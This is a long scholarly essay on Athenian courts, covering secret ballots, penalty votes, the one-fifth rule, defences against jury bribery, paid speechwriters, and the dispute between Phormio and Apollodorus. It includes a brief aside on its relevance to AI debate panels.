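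The *Athenian Constitution* gives a reason for most of these steps. The slot stopped jurors from voting twice, and the two urns stood apart so that nobody could slip in an extra disc. Each juror also exchanged his staff for a bronze voucher when he voted. He needed the voucher to collect his three obols, so he had to vote to be paid. Boegehold (1960) warns in *Aristotle's Athenaion Politeia 65,2* that the text is damaged here and that editors have partly reconstructed this exchange.

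The ballots are better attested. Boegehold describes a fourth-century building in the Agora where excavators found two rectangular water channels standing upright to form a container, with five bronze ballots inside and a sixth on the floor nearby. The ballots were inscribed as public property.

Aristotle says that jurors hid their votes from the litigants, but he does not explain why. The secrecy was probably meant to stop litigants from rewarding or punishing jurors for their votes. It made persuading jurors a safer strategy than bribing or threatening them, at least once the trial had begun.

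Officials then set the discs out on a board with a hole for each one, and the crier announced the totals. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, a simple majority won. Since a tie favoured the defendant, an accuser in a court of 500 needed 251 votes to convict, and the other 249 jurors made no difference to the verdict. It therefore made sense for him to concentrate on undecided jurors rather than those who would never vote for him.

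### Two verdicts, and then two penalties

Jurors had to vote for one side or the other, even if they thought both were partly right. Hippodamus of Miletus, a town planner of the mid-fifth century, thought this forced them to break their oath. He proposed giving each juror a tablet. A juror who wanted to convict would write the penalty on it, one who wanted to acquit would leave it blank, and one who partly agreed with each side could write that.

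Aristotle, in *Politics*, objected that nobody could combine the results. If an accuser demanded 20 minae (2,000 drachmas), one juror might think the defendant owed 10, another 5 and another 4, while others would award the full sum or nothing. Arbitrators could agree on a compromise through discussion, but several hundred jurors could not. Aristotle also denied that jurors broke their oath if they voted to acquit a defendant who they thought owed less than 20 minae, since they only had to decide whether he owed the full 20.

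Neither objection is very strong. Sørensen cites a modern commentator, Trevor Saunders, who asks why the court could not take the average of the jurors' figures. That would have produced an amount, although a juror could have shifted it by writing down an extreme figure. Aristotle's second objection has an odd result, because a juror who believes the defendant owes 19 minae must let him pay nothing. This gave an accuser a reason not to overclaim, since a demand slightly too high could lose him the whole case.

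For some offences the law fixed the penalty. For others, the accuser and the defendant each proposed a penalty after a conviction, and the jurors voted again and had to choose one of the two. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, each side had half a measure of water to argue for its proposal when damages were at stake, and the jurors voted in the same way as before. At Socrates' trial the choice was between death and a fine of 3,000 drachmas.

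In theory, the second vote rewarded moderate proposals. Suppose most jurors think a fine of between 8 and 10 minae would be right, and each votes for whichever proposal is closer to his own figure. If the accuser asks for 20 minae and the defendant offers 2, the halfway point is 11. Most jurors' figures are below it, so the defendant pays only 2. If the accuser asks for 12 instead, the halfway point falls to 7, most jurors' figures are above it, and the defendant pays 12.

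This reasoning is modern, and no ancient author gives it as the purpose of the rule. It also assumes litigants wanted the best result they could get. In Plato's version, Socrates first suggested the city reward him with free meals, and only then offered a fine. A juror who thought exile was the right punishment could not vote for it.

### No discussion, no reasons and no appeal

Jurors voted without discussion in Athens and elsewhere. Aristotle remarks that most lawgivers took steps to prevent jurors from conferring, but he doesn't explain why. Sørensen infers that the purpose was to protect the secrecy of the ballot, since jurors who talked the case over would reveal how they meant to vote. The juries were also too large for a proper discussion. Because jurors didn't confer, a speaker did not have to worry that one well-informed juror would explain his mistakes to the others, but he also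 couldn't win over a few forceful jurors and leave them to persuade the rest.

Jurors voted with bronze discs, which recorded the side they chose but not their reasons. A speaker could therefore offer several unrelated arguments and win even if none convinced a majority. The lack of reasons also made old verdicts easy to misuse. Aeschines complained that a man accused of making an illegal proposal would argue that someone else had got away with a similar one, instead of showing that his own was legal. Nobody could prove that the earlier jury had acquitted for a different reason.

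Hippodamus also wanted a court of appeal, where elders would review cases that seemed badly decided. Sørensen calls the idea a radical departure from Greek practice. Because Athens had no such court, a speaker had to persuade only one jury on one day, so he could use a claim that a week of checking would have discredited.

### Shouting and bystanders

Jurors reacted aloud to speeches. The Greeks called the noise of a crowd *thorybos*, and it probably did more than any rule to keep speakers to the point. Several hundred jurors could shout down a man who bored or annoyed them, and he might lose speaking time while he waited for quiet. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates repeatedly asks his jurors not to interrupt.

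Jurors could shout down an unwelcome truth as easily as an irrelevant story, and Plato complained in the *Republic* that crowds in the courts and elsewhere imposed their ideas of right and wrong on young men by shouting. A skilled speaker could also use the noise. At Ctesiphon's trial, Demosthenes asked the jurors whether Aeschines was Alexander's friend or his hireling, and then told Aeschines to listen to their answer. The published speech doesn't prove that they shouted what he wanted, but he evidently thought it plausible that jurors would.

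Shouting also let jurors learn one another's opinions before they voted. Although they voted in secret and without discussing the case, this made their votes less independent. This matters for AI debate because the case for using a panel of judges depends partly on its members judging separately.

Spectators added to the pressure. Aeschines claimed that Ctesiphon's trial had drawn more of them than anyone could remember at a public case, both citizens standing outside the barrier and visitors from other Greek cities. A speaker who lied in front of them about well-known events risked an outcry and damage to his reputation outside the court. The Athenians may have admitted spectators to discourage such lies, but this is only a guess. Spectators could reproach the jurors for an unpopular verdict, but because the ballot was secret, they could not tell which jurors had voted for it.

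### The one-fifth rule

An accuser in a public suit who won less than a fifth of the votes owed the fine of 1,000 drachmas and lost some of his rights. The same penalty applied if he dropped the case, though Aeschines' six-year delay evidently did not count as dropping it. Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle, described the rule in a work that survives only in later quotations. The quotations differ slightly in wording, and historians disagree about which rights the accuser lost. Some think he could no longer bring the same type of charge. Harris argues that he could never bring any type of public suit again. His best evidence is that a litigant called Apollodorus told his jurors he was running that risk. Harris also argues that the penalty was automatic, with no further vote.

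In a court of 500, an accuser with 251 or more votes won, one with between 100 and 250 lost but paid nothing, and one with 99 or fewer suffered the penalty. The rule discouraged hopeless prosecutions but did little to stop weak ones, which a rich man might still have thought worth the risk. Christ points out that the accuser needed just over half the votes to ruin his enemy, while the defendant needed more than four-fifths to have the accuser punished.

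Christ suggests that a prosecutor could also reduce the risk by having friends share the fine, or by paying someone else to bring the case and joining in as a supporting speaker, who would not lose his rights if the prosecution failed badly. The Athenians could have closed these loopholes or set a higher threshold. Christ infers that they did not want to frighten off honest accusers, on whom the city depended.

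The one-fifth rule also gave the defence a reason to aim for more than an acquittal. Demosthenes twice raised the possibility that the jurors would silence Aeschines for good, the second time by reminding them of the rule. According to a later biography, Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes and left for Rhodes because he was unwilling to pay the 1,000-drachma fine. Harris doubts the biography's reliability because it misdates the original charge, but the fine it describes matches the standard penalty.

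## How the courts guarded against bribery

A litigant who expected a close vote could try to buy the few votes he needed. In the fifth century he would also have known which men to approach. MacDowell explains in *Studies on Greek Law, Oratory and Comedy* that each juror then sat in one court for the whole year, and that a litigant knew which magistrate's court would try his case. By about 370 the Athenians had changed the procedure, in at least two steps, so that nobody could know who would judge a case until the morning of the trial. They had also made bribing a jury a capital crime.

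### Anytus and the fixed juries

The jurors in the chorus of *Wasps*, staged in 422 BC, are old comrades-in-arms from neighbouring communities who serve in the same court. In *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, Carawan thinks this arrangement invited corruption, because a litigant could identify the group and predict where it would sit.

According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, the first man to bribe a jury was Anytus, later one of Socrates' accusers. As a general he had failed to save Pylos, an Athenian fort in the south-western Peloponnese, from the Spartans. When he was prosecuted for this in about 409, he bribed the jury and was acquitted.

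The treatise was written some eighty years after the trial, and it doesn't record how many jurors Anytus bribed or how much he paid them. The story comes straight after a complaint that Pericles had lowered the quality of juries by paying them, so it may have come from opponents of jury pay. An acquittal after a military disaster would have started rumours of bribery even if the jurors were honest. Still, later Athenians evidently believed the story, and they had reason to worry about bribery whether or not the story was true.

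### Bribing by tens

The treatise uses the verb *dekazein* for what Anytus did, a word Greek authors used mainly for bribing jurors. It looks as if it comes from *deka*, "ten". Suda On Line's *to be bribed in tens* (2000) translates a medieval Greek encyclopedia's explanation that bribers used to gather in groups of ten near the courts, at a monument to Lykos, a hero in the shape of a wolf. The story goes back to Eratosthenes, a scholar of the third century BCE, but in MacDowell's translation of his version, the men at the monument are taking bribes, not offering them.

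MacDowell suggests why bribed jurors met in tens. Suppose the jurors belong to ten sections, and officials draw lots on the morning of the trial to decide which section goes to which court. A litigant can't tell in advance which section will hear his case, and few litigants could afford to bribe all 6,000 jurors. Instead, he recruits groups of ten, each with one man from every section, so that exactly one man in each group will be on his jury. He has to pay only that man, so he leaves one drachma with the group's leader, who hands it over after the trial if the man voted as agreed.

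MacDowell admits he has no direct evidence for this scheme, and the etymology is uncertain too. The *Cambridge Greek Lexicon*'s entry for *δεκάζω* suggests the verb may be related to *dechomai*, "receive", and *A Greek-English Lexicon* (Liddell, Scott and Jones, 1940) translates it only as "bribe, corrupt". If the word had nothing to do with ten, someone may have made up the story about Lykos to explain it. Eratosthenes also reports the phrase "Lykos's ten", which is some evidence for real groups of ten, unless it began as a pun on the verb.

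MacDowell also uses the word *dekazein* to date the change in jury selection, arguing that if Anytus bribed jurors in tens in 409, the ten sections must already have existed. This inference is weak even if he is right about the etymology. By his own account, *dekazein* had become the ordinary word for bribing jurors by any method by the middle of the fourth century. The *Constitution* was written later than that, so its author could have used the word for Anytus without knowing how he bribed the jurors.

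### From fixed juries to a daily draw

There is better evidence for the sections than for the groups of ten. In the early fourth century each juror received a letter marking his section at the start of the year, and on court days whole sections were assigned to courts by lot. Aristophanes refers to this system in two plays. In *Assemblywomen*, from the late 390s, the women of Athens take over the city, and their leader, Praxagora, turns the courts into dining halls. She plans to set up the kleroteria in the marketplace and use them to make sure everyone gets dinner. *Wealth*, from 388, has a joke about jurors who want to be enrolled under many letters.

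The joke suggests that jurors cheated by carrying tickets for more than one section. If three of the ten sections were needed on a given day, a man with a ticket for one section had a 30 per cent chance of serving, while a man with tickets for two had a 53 per cent chance. He could also wait until he knew where each section was going and then produce the ticket he preferred, which a fair draw between sections did not prevent. Carawan suggests that some jurors used spare tickets to get into cases where someone was offering bribes.

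The courts next began to draw jurors individually. Eubulus, a comic poet writing in about 370, describes jurors going to their courts "one by one". Aristotle describes essentially the same procedure. Jurors kept their section letters, but men with the same letter no longer went to court as a body.

None of these changes has a firm date. The fixed juries lasted until at least 422, and the sections existed by about 393. MacDowell puts the change from fixed juries to sections before 409. Papakonstantinou (2012), in *Jurors (dikastai) in Athenian Judiciary Binding Curses*, accepts that it may have come in about 409 and that Anytus's acquittal possibly contributed to it. Conover, in *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms*, dates the revision only to between 420 and 380. For individual allotment, Papakonstantinou suggests a date as early as 378/7, and Conover puts it between 380 and 370.

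Historians can't tell whether Anytus bribed a jury before or after the Athenians began assigning jurors on the day of the trial. If Papakonstantinou is right, Anytus could have bribed a fixed jury whose members he knew, and the Athenians responded by assigning jurors on the day. If MacDowell is right, they had already begun doing that, and Anytus found a way around it.

### Death for both parties

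A speech preserved among those of Demosthenes contains a law that allowed a public suit against anyone who bribed a court or accepted such a bribe. Manuscripts of the speech have a verb related to judging, which an early editor changed by one letter to produce a form of *dekazein*. MacDowell regards the correction as certain because the law also mentions offering and accepting money. He suggests that the Athenians passed the law soon after Anytus's acquittal, while Conover dates it between 440 and 409. The text has other oddities, including a clause about conspiracies against the democracy that seems to belong elsewhere, but MacDowell accepts most of it as genuine.

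Bribery was punishable by death. In the 350s Isocrates remarked sarcastically that the Athenians elected the most blatant offenders as generals despite this penalty. Aeschines confirms that both the giver and the taker faced execution. When he prosecuted a politician called Timarchus in about 345, Timarchus complained that no witness had testified to the charge. Aeschines compared the case to that of several people accused by a man named Demophilus of trying to bribe the Assembly and the courts, some of whom had already been tried. If those trials had required explicit testimony, he argued, a witness would have had to swear that he had given or taken a bribe, and so admit to a capital crime.

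Aeschines needed this argument because his own case lacked witnesses, but he was right that witnesses to bribery were hard to find. The severe penalty gave a juror a strong reason to refuse a bribe, and an equally strong reason to keep quiet if he took one. An outsider who suspected bribery could prosecute, but the one-fifth rule made that risky without a witness.

The Athenians added a separate public suit that anyone could bring against a defendant who had bribed the jury to win acquittal on a charge of falsely posing as a citizen. Conover dates this suit to the mid-fourth century and argues that it worked as a limited form of review in a system that otherwise had no appeals. He thinks the prosecutor probably had to show that the first verdict was unjust, so a second jury reconsidered the question the first had decided. The second jury would have been just as vulnerable to a misleading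 speech.

### What each defence did

A briber had to buy more votes on a larger jury. If 45 per cent of the jurors already favoured him and he knew who would sit, he would need 11 more votes on a jury of 201, 26 on a jury of 501 and 76 on a jury of 1,501. Size alone was a modest defence, because a rich man facing death or exile could certainly have afforded to bribe 26 jurors who each earned three obols a day.

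Officials drew the jurors shortly before the speeches, so a briber could not know in advance which ones he needed and had little time afterwards to find them and strike a bargain. Drawing men individually also made groups of ten much less useful to him. If all 6,000 jurors turned up and officials drew a jury of 501 from them, a group of ten would have no members on it about 42 per cent of the time.

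The secret ballot stopped a briber from checking whether a juror had voted as agreed. MacDowell's group leader was supposed to pay only for a favourable vote, but he would have had to take the juror's word for it. A briber could instead promise to pay everyone if he won. But a juror on a jury of 501 would know that his own vote mattered only if the other 500 split evenly, so he could vote as he liked and still expect his money if the briber won.

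The Athenians also assigned magistrates to courts by lot, which made jurors harder to bribe. Under the old system, a litigant who knew which magistrate would preside also knew the courtroom, and therefore the jurors. Conover notes that Aristotle explains the lot as a way to keep anyone from knowing in advance who would preside where. It also kept a corrupt magistrate from arranging to preside over jurors he had already approached. The juror in charge of the water-clock was chosen by lot for a similar reason, since a bribed timekeeper could have given one side longer to speak.

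Conover thinks the draw also affected how jurors saw themselves, since it separated men who might have conspired because they shared a tribe or a letter, and the coloured staffs and ceremony reminded them that they now acted for the city. This is plausible, but no juror left an account of what the ceremony meant to him, so this effect is harder to estimate than the draw's effect on a briber's chances.

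### A worked example

In a jury of 501, a majority is 251. If the briber already has 45 per cent of the votes, or about 225, he needs 26 more. When the jury is drawn from a larger pool, only some of the men he bribes will be on it. For an average of 26 of them to be selected, he must bribe 26 × *N* / 501 men, where *N* is the size of the pool. That is about 104 men if 2,000 attend, and about 311 if all 6,000 do.

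| | Jury known in advance | Drawn from 2,000 | Drawn from 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents he must bribe to expect 26 on the jury | 26 | 104 | 311 |
| His chance of winning | certain | 54% | 53% |
| Opponents he must bribe for a 95% chance | 26 | 164 | 511 |

A briber who knew who would be on the jury would need only 26 bribes. If the jury were drawn at random from a pool of 200 or 600, he would have to bribe half the pool, 100 or 300 people, for an exactly even chance of winning, and many more to be safe against an unlucky draw.

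The example assumes that 45 per cent of each pool favours the briber, that he can identify the other 55 per cent, and that everyone he bribes attends and votes as agreed. It also assumes that each man in the pool has an equal chance of selection and that the speeches change nobody's mind. The figures in the first row rise to about 47, 189 and 566 if he can't identify his opponents and bribes men at random, because nearly half of the bribes then go to jurors who would have voted for him anyway. They double if half the men he bribes take his money and vote against him.

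With MacDowell's groups of ten, a briber would have known how many of his men would be on the jury. Suppose there are ten sections of 501 men, each section forms a jury, and each group has one man from every section. A briber who recruits 26 groups, or 260 men, is certain to have 26 of them on his jury. If officials instead draw 501 jurors individually from the same 5,010 men, he has little better than an even chance of getting that many. This is a good reason for the change to individual allotment, although no ancient source gives it.

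In this example, late allotment may also not have cost the briber much more money. If he promised to pay only men who served on his jury, he would still expect to pay about 26. The bigger problem for him was that more people would know what he was doing, and the penalty was death. If each man he approached had a 1 per cent chance of giving him away, the chance of exposure would be 23 per cent with 26 men, 65 per cent with 104 and 96 per cent with 311. The 1 per cent is invented, but the risk would rise steeply at any plausible rate.

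Once the draw was random, the number of bribes needed for an even chance of winning depended on the size of the pool, not the size of the jury. But a larger jury still made it harder to win with fewer bribes. A man who bribed 50 of the 2,000 men who attended would have about a 23 per cent chance of winning with a jury of 201 and about a 10 per cent chance with a jury of 501.

A well-informed briber probably faced something closer to the smaller pool. Papakonstantinou points out that the 6,000 jurors stayed the same all year, and that men from demes near the city may have served more often. A briber who knew the regulars could ignore jurors who rarely came.

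### Whether the reforms worked

Papakonstantinou and Conover disagree about bribery in the fourth century. Papakonstantinou thinks that litigants would have had little reason even to attempt large-scale bribery once jurors were allotted individually. Conover calls judicial bribery "a persistent and unsolved problem". He points to the repeated changes in jury selection, the later prosecutions that Aeschines mentions, and the decision in 346/5 to re-register every citizen for fear that foreigners had corruptly obtained citizenship.

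These facts show that the Athenians kept worrying about corruption, but not that bribery was common. The re-registration took place in the demes, so it is only indirect evidence about juries. A city might also keep improving a procedure that already worked fairly well.

There are few specific allegations of bribery, and most come from people trying to win a case. In a speech of 388, a prosecutor claimed that the defendant Philocrates and his associate Ergocles had boasted of bribing more than 2,100 jurors. Either the two men or the prosecutor exaggerated, since that would be over a third of the whole panel and about seven times the 300 men needed for an even chance in the worked example. The Athenians executed Ergocles despite the supposed bribes, though the Assembly may have tried him instead of a jury.

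At the end of the fifth century, another litigant denounced his opponent's friend as a corrupter of the courts. Eubulus listed allotment machines among the things for sale in the marketplace, and Conover cites the fragment as evidence that people sold places on juries. The fragment is a joke, though, and may mean only that people in Athens would sell anything.

When Demosthenes prosecuted Aeschines in 343, he opened by complaining that people were canvassing the jurors. Papakonstantinou cites this as evidence that litigants tampered with juries between the draw and the trial, though canvassing isn't necessarily bribery. If Demosthenes was telling the truth, Aeschines' supporters were concentrating on the only time when they could know whom to approach. That is what one would expect if late allotment had made earlier approaches unattractive, but it also shows that the draw left a brief opportunity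 to influence jurors.

Conover knows of no case of a juror being prosecuted for taking a bribe, but that doesn't show that jurors took none. Bribery prosecutions of public figures were common. Conover counts 32 certain trials and another 22 that are less certain, and at least 36 of the 54 ended in conviction. A rival of the accused brought 23 of the 24 well-attested cases in which both parties are known. An ordinary juror had no political rivals watching him, and his vote was secret, so few people would have had both a motive to prosecute a bribed juror and the evidence to do it.

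The Old Oligarch, the anonymous author of a pamphlet hostile to the democracy and usually dated to the 420s, concedes that courts with fewer jurors would be easier to bribe. He had no obvious reason to defend Athens's large juries, so his remark is some support for their size. It also suggests that people had thought about bribing juries before Anytus did it. But if the usual date is right, he wrote under the fixed juries, so his remark is not evidence for the later draw.

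The reforms made it much harder to buy a majority, and nobody has identified a fourth-century verdict that was certainly bought. But historians can't measure how often bribery happened, or rule out that a few bribes decided a close case. Papakonstantinou thinks the attempts that did occur were probably in high-profile trials where opinion was already divided. Fewer bribes would be needed in such trials, because someone who already has the support of 49 per cent of a known jury of 501 needs only 6 more votes.

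### What the defences left open

Some Athenians also tried to influence juries with magic, hiding curses written on sheets of lead in the hope of ruining an opponent's case. Papakonstantinou discusses three that seem to mention jurors. One, from the fourth century, asks the god Palaimon to make the jurors think that a man called Aristophanes and his supporters are saying unjust things. Another, now damaged, appears to curse the "witnesses or jurors" of a man called Kallias. Some scholars think the writer suspected the jury was biased, but Papakonstantinou thinks the writer may only have expected the jurors to find Kallias convincing.

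The curse against Aristophanes was aimed at how speeches sounded to the jurors, which drawing jurors by lot could not protect. A speaker addressed whichever men the lot had chosen, so he didn't need their names in advance, and he could give the same speech to 501 of them as to 201. Nor did he need to check their votes, because a juror he had persuaded would want to vote for him. The bribery law forbade supporting speakers to take money for appearing in court, but it did not mention taking money to write a litigant's speech.

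## Paid speechwriters and what they did to juries

A litigant who hired a speechwriter (logographer) explained his case to him. The speechwriter then wrote a speech, which the client memorized because, as Devereaux notes, reading it out was bad form. According to Bers and Lanni, speakers never mentioned their speechwriters and generally pretended to be improvising. Jurors therefore often heard professionally written speeches from men who presented themselves as amateurs, and they had no sure way to tell who had written a speech.

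### The trade and its reputation

Ancient writers named Antiphon as the first man to write court speeches for others. The historian Thucydides thought nobody could help a man with a court case more, but said ordinary Athenians distrusted Antiphon because he was known to be clever. According to a later biography, translated on the website Attalus, a comic poet mocked him for loving money. Before he took up oratory, he had supposedly set up a room in Corinth and advertised on the door that he could cure distress with words, though the story may be about another man of the same name.

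Antiphon helped lead the oligarchic coup of 411, and after it collapsed he stood trial for treason. In a surviving fragment of his defence, he argues that a speechwriter had no motive to overthrow a democracy, because he made his living from its courts. The court sentenced Antiphon to death, although Thucydides considered his defence the best anyone had made on a capital charge.

Lysias, a resident foreigner, probably began writing speeches for pay after the oligarchs of 404 seized his family's property. Isaeus specialised in inheritance disputes. Demosthenes first went to court to sue the guardians who had mismanaged his inheritance, and he wrote speeches for other people before and during his political career. Hyperides, also a politician, wrote the speech for Epicrates, who bought a perfume shop along with its debts. Whitehead's *Tradition and Originality* (2003) describes such men as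 experts in law and, more importantly, in the rhetoric needed to win over enormous juries.

Pro Rhetoric's *A Speechwriter's Guide to the Greeks* calls speechwriters' fees high, but no reliable price for a court speech survives. The best-known figure from the period, the 1,000 drachmas that Isocrates charged for a course of teaching, is weak evidence for the price of a speech. One of the court speeches attributed to Isocrates is only a few pages long, so it may have been cheap, and its speaker says he is poor. In the Center for Hellenic Studies' *Amateur Litigants, Amateur Speakers*, Bers warns against assuming that a poor man could not have afforded Isocrates' fee.

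Isocrates later gave up the work for teaching and didn't like to be reminded of it. In his *Antidosis*, he says that calling him a writer for the courts is like calling Phidias, who made the great statue of Athena, a maker of dolls. His adopted son denied that Isocrates had ever written court speeches, but Aristotle said that booksellers were selling bundles of them. The critic Dionysius of Halicarnassus, who reports both claims, concluded that Isocrates had written a few, and six survive.

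Isocrates had reason to be embarrassed, because "speechwriter" was a term of abuse. According to CriticaLink's *logographer*, Plato's Socrates objected that speechwriters cared only about persuasion, not truth. Early in a speech that Hyperides wrote for him, Epicrates calls his opponent Athenogenes a speechwriter, a man of the marketplace and, worst of all, an Egyptian. Epicrates evidently expected the jurors to despise speechwriters but not to ask whether he had hired one.

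### How much the client contributed

In 1968 the classicist Kenneth Dover questioned whether speechwriters wrote the whole of each speech attributed to them. He regarded the speechwriter as a consultant who might write everything for one client and only improve a draft for another. If so, many speeches were joint work, and it is hard to tell from style alone which of the speeches attributed to Lysias are his. *Lysias in Athens* explains that a text passed from the litigant to the speechwriter and then to a bookseller before it reached readers, and that it could have changed at any stage.

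Critics have objected to the word "consultant" because the Greek *logographos* means someone who writes speeches, not someone who advises on them. They also point out that Dionysius of Halicarnassus treats Lysias as a literary artist and never hints at collaboration. But Dionysius lived more than three centuries after Lysias and knew the speeches only as finished texts. Stephen Usher's 1976 reply to Dover relied partly on Plato, a younger contemporary of Lysias who treated him as an author with a recognisable style. Plato is better evidence than Dionysius, but Lysias could have had his own style and still used parts of a client's draft.

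Most scholars have sided with Usher over Dover, though the two positions differ little in practice. Bers describes a range, from speechwriters who delivered their own work, to clients who bought a complete speech and some coaching in how to deliver it, to litigants who had less help. The dispute matters most for speeches that seem to capture the client's personality. On Dover's view, some of that personality may be the client's own, whereas the usual view is that the speechwriter invented it.

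### The tools of the trade

Ancient critics called the skill of writing in a client's character *ethopoeia*, and they admired Lysias for it. In *On the Murder of Eratosthenes*, his client Euphiletus has killed his wife's lover. The law allowed a man to kill an adulterer caught in the act, but the dead man's family apparently claimed that Euphiletus had lured him to the house. Lysias answers this, the main charge, by making Euphiletus seem much too trusting to plan an ambush, which also makes him likeable. Euphiletus tells the jurors that when the baby cried one night, he sent his wife downstairs to feed it, and she locked him in as a joke. He went to sleep and only later learned that her lover had been in the house. In the passage that Bers and Lanni quote, he says that on the night of the killing he went from house to house for help and found that some of his friends were out of town, whereas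 a man who had planned an ambush would have had his friends ready.

Another common device was to apologise for being a poor speaker. The young man on trial in Antiphon's *On the Murder of Herodes* begins by wishing that his skill in speaking and his experience of the world were equal to his misfortunes. A professional wrote this carefully balanced sentence for him. Bers and Lanni suggest that such apologies protected a speaker from the charge of being a sycophant, the Athenian word for a man who abused the courts for profit.

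Speakers had to explain away legal knowledge for the same reason, and Christ gives two examples. Epicrates says that fear of Athenogenes has driven him to study the laws night and day. In a speech preserved among those of Demosthenes, a young prosecutor has just cited a fourth law against his opponent. He admits that he has looked into most of what the man has done, which presents his legal research as research into the man's crimes.

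Speakers who lacked witnesses argued from *eikos*, or likelihood. The clearest examples are in the *Tetralogies*, three sets of practice speeches attributed to Antiphon, each with two speeches for either side of an imaginary case. In the first set, someone has killed a man and his slave in the street at night. The prosecutor says that robbers would have taken their cloaks, so the killer was probably an enemy. He argues that the defendant is the most likely culprit, because the defendant had hated the victim for years and was about to face a ruinous lawsuit from him.

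The defendant accepts that he is the obvious suspect but argues that this points to his innocence, because he must have known that everyone would suspect him and so was the last person who would have taken the risk. He says that someone else who hated the victim could have killed him and counted on the defendant being blamed, and that passers-by might have frightened robbers away before they could take the cloaks. The prosecutor replies that if fear of suspicion stopped the man with the most to lose from the lawsuit, it would even more surely have stopped enemies with less at stake, and then nobody would have committed the murder.

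Both sides argue from the same fact, the old enmity. It supports the prosecutor only if hatred drives men to murder more often than fear of suspicion holds them back, and neither side offers evidence about that. A juror would have had to decide which account of human nature seemed more plausible to him. The defendant waits until his last speech to say that he was at home that night and to offer his slaves for questioning. The speeches are exercises, so they show what Antiphon or another teacher thought a pupil should practise, not how real jurors responded.

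Attacks on character could be much cruder. Christ quotes *Against Aristogeiton*, another speech in the Demosthenic collection, which describes the defendant's behaviour in prison. He stole a document from a fellow prisoner, and when they fought over it he lost and bit off the man's nose. The other prisoners then refused to share food, drink or fire with him. The speaker calls the victim as a witness and asks whether Athens should tolerate a man whom convicts had shunned.

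Litigants also reminded jurors of what they had done for the city. In *Defence against a Charge of Taking Bribes*, a client of Lysias lists his payments for warships and festival choruses, which come to more than ten talents (a talent was 6,000 drachmas), and says the law required less than a quarter of that. He asks for gratitude in return. Defendants appealed to pity by weeping and bringing their children before the jurors. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates refuses to do this, but first mentions that he has three sons, two of them still small.

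Examples of selective narrative are harder to find, because a reader who has only one side's speech usually can't tell what it leaves out. The quarrel between Phormio and Apollodorus is an exception.

### Phormio against Apollodorus

Pasion began as a slave in an Athenian bank, won his freedom, took over the business and became a citizen. He freed his own slave, Phormio. According to the Foundation of the Hellenic World, Pasion leased the bank to Phormio for eight years, shortly before his own death in 370/69. Phormio then married Pasion's widow, Archippe, and became guardian of his younger son, Pasicles. The elder son, Apollodorus, was already 24.

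About twenty years later Apollodorus sued Phormio for twenty talents, which he said was bank capital that Phormio had kept. The sum would have paid a jury of 500 for 480 days. Phormio entered a special plea that the suit was inadmissible because Apollodorus had already released him from all claims. This plea meant that his side spoke first. Phormio was old and foreign-born, and a friend, perhaps Demosthenes himself, spoke for him. The speech is Demosthenes' *For Phormio* (speech 36, translated by A. T. Murray, 1936).

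Apollodorus later complained that the speech made such an impression that the jurors refused to hear a single word from him. He lost, and owed a sixth of what he had claimed, or 20,000 drachmas. He had a reason to say that he never got a hearing, but the trial was recent and public, so he probably didn't invent the whole story. If his account is true, several hundred men who had sworn to judge fairly decided a case worth twenty talents after hearing only one side.

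Apollodorus then sued one of Phormio's witnesses, Stephanus, for false testimony. Stephanus had testified that Phormio challenged Apollodorus before an arbitrator to open Pasion's will, that Apollodorus refused, and that a document Phormio produced was a true copy of the will. In his speech *Against Stephanus 1*, the forty-fifth in the same collection (translated by Murray, 1939), Apollodorus reargues most of the original dispute before a new jury.

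| Subject | *For Phormio* | *Against Stephanus* |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven talents that Pasion owed the bank, according to the lease | Deposits that Pasion had lent out at interest | Money that Phormio took and disguised as a debt |
| Pasion's will | Genuine | A forgery by Phormio |
| Phormio's marriage to Archippe | A sensible way to protect the bank | An outrage by a slave against his master's family |
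| Phormio's poor Greek | A reason to let his friends speak | A misleading sign of simplicity in a cunning man |
| Pasicles' decision not to sue | The strongest proof that Phormio was honest | Grounds to suspect that Phormio was Pasicles' father |
| Apollodorus' way of life | Luxury, with little spent on the city | Modest living, with lavish spending on the city |

Both sides agreed on the lease's wording about the eleven talents but explained it differently. Phormio's friend said Pasion had lent this money on the security of land and lodging-houses. Phormio was not yet a citizen and could not have recovered such loans, so he preferred to have Pasion as his debtor. Apollodorus asked who would hand a bank to a manager who had let it run up such a shortfall. He said Phormio had invented the debt so that, if anyone found the money in his hands, he could claim to have received it in repayment.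 A juror who knew nothing about banking could have believed either explanation.

Apollodorus was less straightforward about the rent. He quoted it as two talents and forty minae (160 minae) a year and asked whether anyone would pay so much for "the counter, the site, and the books". But the lease also covered Pasion's shield factory, which accounted for 60 of the 160 minae, so leaving it out made the rent for the bank seem 60 per cent higher than it was. Phormio's friend had also left out the factory, but for the opposite purpose. He told the jurors that Phormio had paid the full 160 minae and still saved the bank, when other bankers who paid no rent had gone under.

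Pasicles' silence weakened Apollodorus's case against Phormio. Demosthenes argued in Phormio's defence that a dishonest guardian would have found it much easier to rob Pasicles, who was a child, than Apollodorus, who was 24, yet Pasicles had grown up and made no complaint. Apollodorus had no evidence that Phormio had cheated Pasicles too. Instead, he told the jurors that he knew Pasicles was his mother's son but was not sure who the father was. In his account, Pasicles stayed silent out of loyalty to his real father, Phormio. Apollodorus had said near the start of the speech that it was perhaps not proper for a son to explain how his mother came to marry Phormio, so he knew how serious the insinuation was.

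The speeches differ just as sharply on Phormio's origins. His friend named three other masters who had given their wives in marriage to their former slaves. He also pointed out that Pasion had once belonged to the banker Archestratus. He argued that if a former master's family could claim a freedman's wealth, then Archestratus' son, who was now poor, could claim everything that Phormio and Apollodorus owned. Apollodorus did not answer this argument. He asked each juror to think of the slave he had left at home and imagine suffering the same treatment from him. This appeal required the jurors to identify with slave-owners and forget that Apollodorus' own father had been a slave.

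Both speeches contain attacks on character that are hard to believe. In the speech that won the first trial, Demosthenes said that Apollodorus wore soft cloaks, kept mistresses although he had a wife, went about with three attendants, and had spent only a tiny fraction of his income on public services. The last charge was probably unfair, since according to Murray, Apollodorus had commanded a warship with distinction and spent very generously on it. In the other speech, Apollodorus accused Phormio of seducing citizens' wives and Stephanus of walking about with a gloomy face to discourage people from asking him for money.

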